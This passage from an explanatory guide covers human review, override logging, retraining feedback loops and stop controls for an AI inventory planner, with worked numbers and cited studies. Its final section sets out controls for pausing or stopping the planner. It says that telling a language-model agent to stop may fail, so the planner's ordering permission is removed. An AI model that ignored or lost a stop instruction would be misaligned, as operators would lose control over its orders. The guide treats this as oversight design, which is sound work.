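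| Review the 2% that software flags | 10 | Bad orders that look normal to the flagging rule |
| Audit 100 random orders afterwards | 5 | Rare errors, and it can't stop an order that has gone out |

Five hundred hours is the work of more than 60 full-time buyers. If a company requires approval for every order but employs only five buyers, they have about 14 seconds per order. They will accept most recommendations and make some mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

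Reviewing only exceptions gives buyers time to think, but it also makes them depend on the system to flag problems. People who use automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks tend to overlook problems the system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Flags that miss a slow drift

A rule that flags any order differing greatly from the planner's own forecast catches a missing price feed or an extra zero. It can't catch the sold-out loop, because the forecast and the orders fall together.

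Suppose the rule flags orders more than 40% above or below the forecast. In the running example, each week's order replaces the previous week's sales. With a forecast of 100 and a stock level of 113.5, the order is below 60 in about 2.3% of weeks. Once the loop has lowered the forecast to 91.8, the lower limit is 55, and only 1.2% of orders fall below it. No order reaches the upper limit, because the shop can't sell more than it stocks. If all 10,000 daily orders were like this one, review time would fall from about 11 hours to 6 while the cost of shortages and leftovers rose by 27%. A manager might take the lighter workload as a sign that the planner was improving.

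The company therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the current forecast:

- The item sells out more often than its critical fractile allows.
- The stock target is more than 10% away from the last level a person reviewed.
- The record shows stock, but the item has stopped selling at the rate it sold before the gap.
- Sales are falling while similar items in the holdout group sell as usual.
- The order is unusually expensive or the company can't cancel it.

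The possible gain matters too, because buyers don't necessarily focus on the products where they add the most value. In the later spare parts experiment, Kesavan and colleagues found that buyers changed the forecasts of 82% of high-margin established products and 79% of low-margin ones. The changes increased profits on the high-margin products but had no clear effect on the low-margin ones.

Software should also group flags that have the same cause. If one late truck triggers 150 flags, a buyer can then make one decision about the truck instead of spending seven and a half hours on separate orders.

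Finally, buyers should check a random sample of the orders that no rule has flagged. Checking 40 a day takes two hours. If buyers find 8 bad orders among the 800 they check in a month, about 1% of unflagged orders are bad. That is nearly 100 bad orders a day, so the company needs better rules for flagging them.

### What to record

When a buyer changes an order, the software should save the change as a separate record and leave the recommendation as it was. Suppose 24 units are on the shelf and a street festival is coming:

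| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 90 units |
| Final order | 150 units |
| Reason | Street festival outside the shop on Saturday |
| Evidence | City permit; sales during last year's festival |
| Expiry date | Sunday night |

*Against your better judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organizations would forecast better if they limited adjustments, required managers to justify them in writing and assessed the results. The form for recording reasons should be short, or buyers will paste in the same reason every time. It should also include a "no specific evidence" option, because the company can find out how often hunches are right only if buyers can record them as hunches.

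These fields help prevent three mistakes in retraining. One is crediting the planner with a result that the buyer produced. Suppose customers want 165 units in the festival week. The buyer's order brings stock to 174, leaving 9 unsold at a cost of 9. The planner's recommendation of 90 units would have brought stock to only 114, which is 51 too few, at a cost of 153. If the company stores only the planner's version number and the outcome, the week looks like a success for the planner. A reinforcement learning system might then receive the week's profit as a reward for recommending 90 units.

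Warnings can cause the same problem. Suppose the planner predicts shortages at 20 stores, staff rush extra stock to them and none runs out. A new version trained on these outcomes, with no record of the extra stock, will learn that the stores were safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem for risk scores in general. When people act on a score, they change the outcome, and a replacement score that doesn't account for this is miscalibrated.

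Another mistake is to train the planner to copy the buyer's orders. The buyer ordered enough for 174 customers and 165 came, so even this good override was slightly too high. Other overrides are habits, such as cutting an order after a stockout, and the planner would copy those too. The company should train the planner on demand and use the final order only to work out how much the shop could have sold. The buyer's reason for the override can become an input, so that after several festivals the planner may be able to predict demand for the next one itself.

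A company can also let a temporary correction become permanent. Suppose a shop holds no safety stock, and roadworks cut its demand from 100 to 60 for a month. A buyer tells the system to stock 40% less than the forecast, which works until the planner retrains on that month and lowers its forecast to 60. If the 40% cut is still in place, the shop now stocks 36. When the road reopens, demand returns to 100, but the shop can sell only 36, so the next forecast is 36 and the stock level falls to 21.6, then 13. An expiry date removes the cut when the roadworks end. The company should also mark that month in the training data, or the planner will still start with a forecast of 60.

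If buyers renew the same correction month after month, the planner probably lacks an input or a cost, and developers should add it.

### When acceptance counts as confirmation

Accepted recommendations can do more damage to the training data than overrides, because nobody investigates them. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment as a result, the patient may die even if treatment would have saved them. The hospital's data will still show a correct prediction, so the next version of the model learns from that death and makes more predictions like it.

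Adam and colleagues simulated yearly retraining on hospital records, assuming the worst case, in which every false alarm came true. The models got worse at predicting what would have happened without them, but this kind of decline can look like an improvement when developers score a model against the recorded outcomes. With a false alarm rate of 20%, complex neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple model because they fit the false records better. In a test on income data, frequent retraining did extra harm only when the model learned from a sliding window of recent data, as many supply chain planners do.

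Human correction helped considerably. A model with a 20% false alarm rate whose users caught half of its errors at random degraded less than a model with a 10% rate whose users caught none. Automatic correction was less promising, since none of three methods for finding the false records in credit data did better than chance.

A planner can cause the same kind of error when it recommends dropping products. Suppose it wrongly marks 100 products as dead and buyers accept 80 of the recommendations. Those 80 products then sell nothing because they are no longer stocked, which seems to confirm that the planner was right. If the company also counts each acceptance as a correct answer, it will record the planner as 80% accurate even though all 100 recommendations were wrong.

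People often accept a recommendation because it is convenient. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* examined nine European hotels whose managers received price recommendations from software. In 52.2% of price updates, the manager had accepted every recommendation for a type of room for a whole week. The managers were busy and the recommendations may well have been good, but it would be a mistake to count these updates as thousands of independent expert opinions.

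A later paper, *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024), examines where the process ends if each version of a model learns from decisions that people made with the previous version's help. The answer depends on whether people improve the model's advice. Suppose decisions have a quality score from 0 to 100, and people fix a fifth of the model's shortfall but lose 2 points through their own mistakes. A model that starts at 70 leads to decisions that score 70 + 6 − 2 = 74, so the next version scores 74, the one after it 77.2, and so on up to 90. A model that starts at 95 declines to 90. At 90, the model agrees perfectly with its users, and the company can't tell from their agreement that both could do better.

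Sühr and colleagues tested this with 1,408 people, who each solved ten puzzles that involved packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. People usually improved on the model's advice but sometimes submitted a worse solution than the model's, although the two were easy to compare. Paying them for better answers made no detectable difference. The results suggest that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value, though this figure is specific to these puzzles. A shop also has an advantage over the company that Sühr and colleagues model, because its sales show what customers wanted whenever the shelf doesn't run empty.

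Adam and colleagues suggest measuring a model's influence on its users by asking for their opinion just before and just after showing the prediction, in a random sample of cases. Buyers could do this for the 40 random orders they check each day. If their own figures average 110 and their final orders average 95 after they see a recommendation of 90, their acceptance is weak evidence that 90 was right. For all other orders, the log should distinguish "accepted after review" from "nobody looked".

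### Ignoring some overrides at random

Buyers rarely find out whether an override helped, because they never see what the recommendation would have achieved. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a rational person who sees outcomes for only some decisions may never learn how good a machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

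A company can test whether overrides improve on the planner's recommendations by randomizing them. When a buyer proposes an override, the software ignores it in, say, 10% of cases and sends the planner's recommendation unchanged. The company should then compare the two groups by profit rather than estimated shortage costs, because it can observe profit even when a product sells out and the remaining demand goes unrecorded.

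Suppose buyers propose 300 overrides a week, so the software ignores 30. After the company subtracts each item's usual profit, the profit per order has a standard deviation of 60. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 10 per override, the company needs about 314 ignored overrides, which takes ten or eleven weeks. If overrides do gain 10 each, the test costs about 3,140 in lost profit.

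A loss limit caps how much the company can lose by ignoring any one override. If the software recommends a stock of 114 and the buyer wants 174, ignoring her could leave up to 60 customers without the item, at a cost of 3 each, or 180 in total. With a limit of 200 per order, this override can enter the test. Ignoring an override that raises stock to 214 could cost 300, so the software always carries it out. The company should also exclude medicines and other goods whose absence could hurt someone. However, the limit removes the largest overrides from the test, and earlier studies found that large changes help more often than small ones, so the test could make buyers look less useful than they are.

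The first spare parts experiment is a precedent for this kind of test. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the experiment ran for 12 months and that overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market, despite the overall loss. A retailer that looked only at the average might have banned its most valuable overrides. The company should tell buyers about the test in advance and watch whether they start asking for bigger changes to offset the ones it ignores.

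### Learning from late responses

A company that doesn't want to ignore its buyers may be able to learn from their delays. Hotels usually raise prices when demand is high, so a simple comparison can suggest that high prices attract guests. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* gets around this with the time between a recommendation and the manager's response:

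1. Demand for a date rises, and the software recommends a higher price.
2. The manager is busy and leaves the old price in place for a few days.
3. The manager logs in and accepts the recommendation.
4. Demand is about the same just before and just after the change, so a drop in bookings shows the effect of the price.

A single hotel had too few bookings for this simple comparison, so the researchers used all price changes and controlled for the recommended price, which reflected what the software and the manager knew about demand. When they left the recommended price out, higher prices often seemed to increase bookings or hardly affect them. When they included it, most estimates showed that higher prices reduced bookings, as expected. A company that overwrites its recommendations with the final decisions can't do this analysis.

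The researchers suggest applying the method to stock. Suppose the planner recommends larger displays on Monday, and some buyers approve them that day while others wait until Thursday, their usual ordering day. Comparing the two groups' sales from Monday to Wednesday then indicates what the extra display is worth, which helps to estimate β. This works only if the delay is unrelated to demand. At one hotel, the manager made 25% of price updates on Saturdays and only 4% on Thursdays, which looks like a work schedule. But if a buyer waits because she has heard that a competitor is about to cut prices, the comparison is misleading.

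### Advice that people will follow only sometimes

Once a company knows how often buyers follow the planner, it can take this into account in the recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this adherence-aware recommendation. They assume that a person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what they usually do:

actual decisions = θ × recommended decisions + (1 − θ) × usual decisions

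The software then looks for the advice that gives the best results from this mixture. The best advice can differ from the best plan when one step depends on the next. Suppose a buyer normally uses a local supplier and earns 100. The planner has found an overseas supplier that would earn 110, but only if the buyer also reorders early. If she switches supplier and then reorders at her usual time, the shelf runs empty and she earns 40. When she follows each step with probability θ, the expected profit is:

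(1 − θ) × 100 + θ × [θ × 110 + (1 − θ) × 40]

When θ is 0.9, this is 102.7, but when θ is 0.8, it is 96.8, which is worse than never mentioning the overseas supplier. The planner should recommend the switch only if θ is above about 0.86.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice that assumes people will always follow it can be arbitrarily worse than current practice. In their simulation of machine maintenance, where the operator by default never made repairs, such advice yielded up to 13.34% less than adherence-aware advice, but there was no loss when the adherence rate θ was 0.88 or higher. Adherence also doesn't change the best advice when one decision has no effect on the next, as with a shop's daily bread order when unsold loaves are thrown away at closing time.

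The basic model treats departures from the advice as a fixed habit, so it doesn't cover buyers who depart from it because they know something new. A company also shouldn't use the model to justify inflating recommendations. If the planner adds 10% because buyers usually cut 10%, the buyers will probably notice and cut 20%. Giving buyers information they lack may be more useful. In an experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), people did better with recommendations designed to complement their knowledge than with ones designed to automate the decision.

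### Who can stop the planner

Gieger and Metzger advise companies to settle decision rights, thresholds and escalation paths before a disruption. For a planner, that means separate controls for retraining and ordering:

| Action | Who can take it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pause retraining | Any buyer or analyst who sees an alarm | The current version keeps ordering |
| Stop one product group | The buyer responsible for it | A simple rule orders for that group |
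| Stop all ordering | A duty manager | The simple rule takes over everywhere |
| Restart | A manager who doesn't answer for the planner's results | A few items return first |

Pausing retraining causes little disruption and is easy to undo, so it shouldn't require permission. Stopping all orders is more serious, but someone must be able to do it whenever the planner can act. If orders go out at 6 p.m. and the only authorized manager leaves at 5 p.m., no one can stop them. The stop control should remove the planner's permission to place orders. Telling a language model agent to stop is not enough, because it may misinterpret the instruction or lose it when its notes get long.

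The rule that replaces a stopped planner should be simple enough for staff to calculate by hand, such as filling the shelf to a fixed level. The company should set these levels in advance, using figures that a person has reviewed, and store them where the planner can't change them. If the rule takes its demand figures from the latest forecast, it will continue the drift that caused the stop. The levels should be slightly high. For the running item, a level of 120 costs only about 1.3 a week more than the ideal level of 113.5, so a false alarm adds little cost. A cap on total spending, like the order budgets in the Beer Game, can limit the harm before anyone notices a problem, but staff would still need a rule for what to order.

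Staff can easily forget goods in transit when they switch to manual ordering. In the earlier base-stock example, the correct order was only 9 units because 200 were already on the way. Staff who can't see those open orders will order 209, and the surplus will arrive in two weeks. They need a list of open orders that works without the planner, and they should call suppliers about any large order that is overdue. The company also has to clear unsent recommendations, or the planner may send them when it restarts. The rollback plan described earlier covers reversing a faulty version's orders.

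A simple rule also needs people who know how to use it. In the classroom game, the ordering formula did better when a person made the final decision. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that relying on automated output discourages the reasoning and checking that keep people competent. After two years of approving recommendations, a buyer may have forgotten how to set a safety stock.

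Buyers can maintain these skills by regularly taking turns running the holdout group, using the same rule the company would use in an emergency. The company needs this group for comparison anyway. Twice a year, the company should also stop the planner for one product group without warning the buyers and time how long they take to place correct orders. The drill should include restarting the planner, because the most likely error at that point is that the buyer and the planner both order the same goods.
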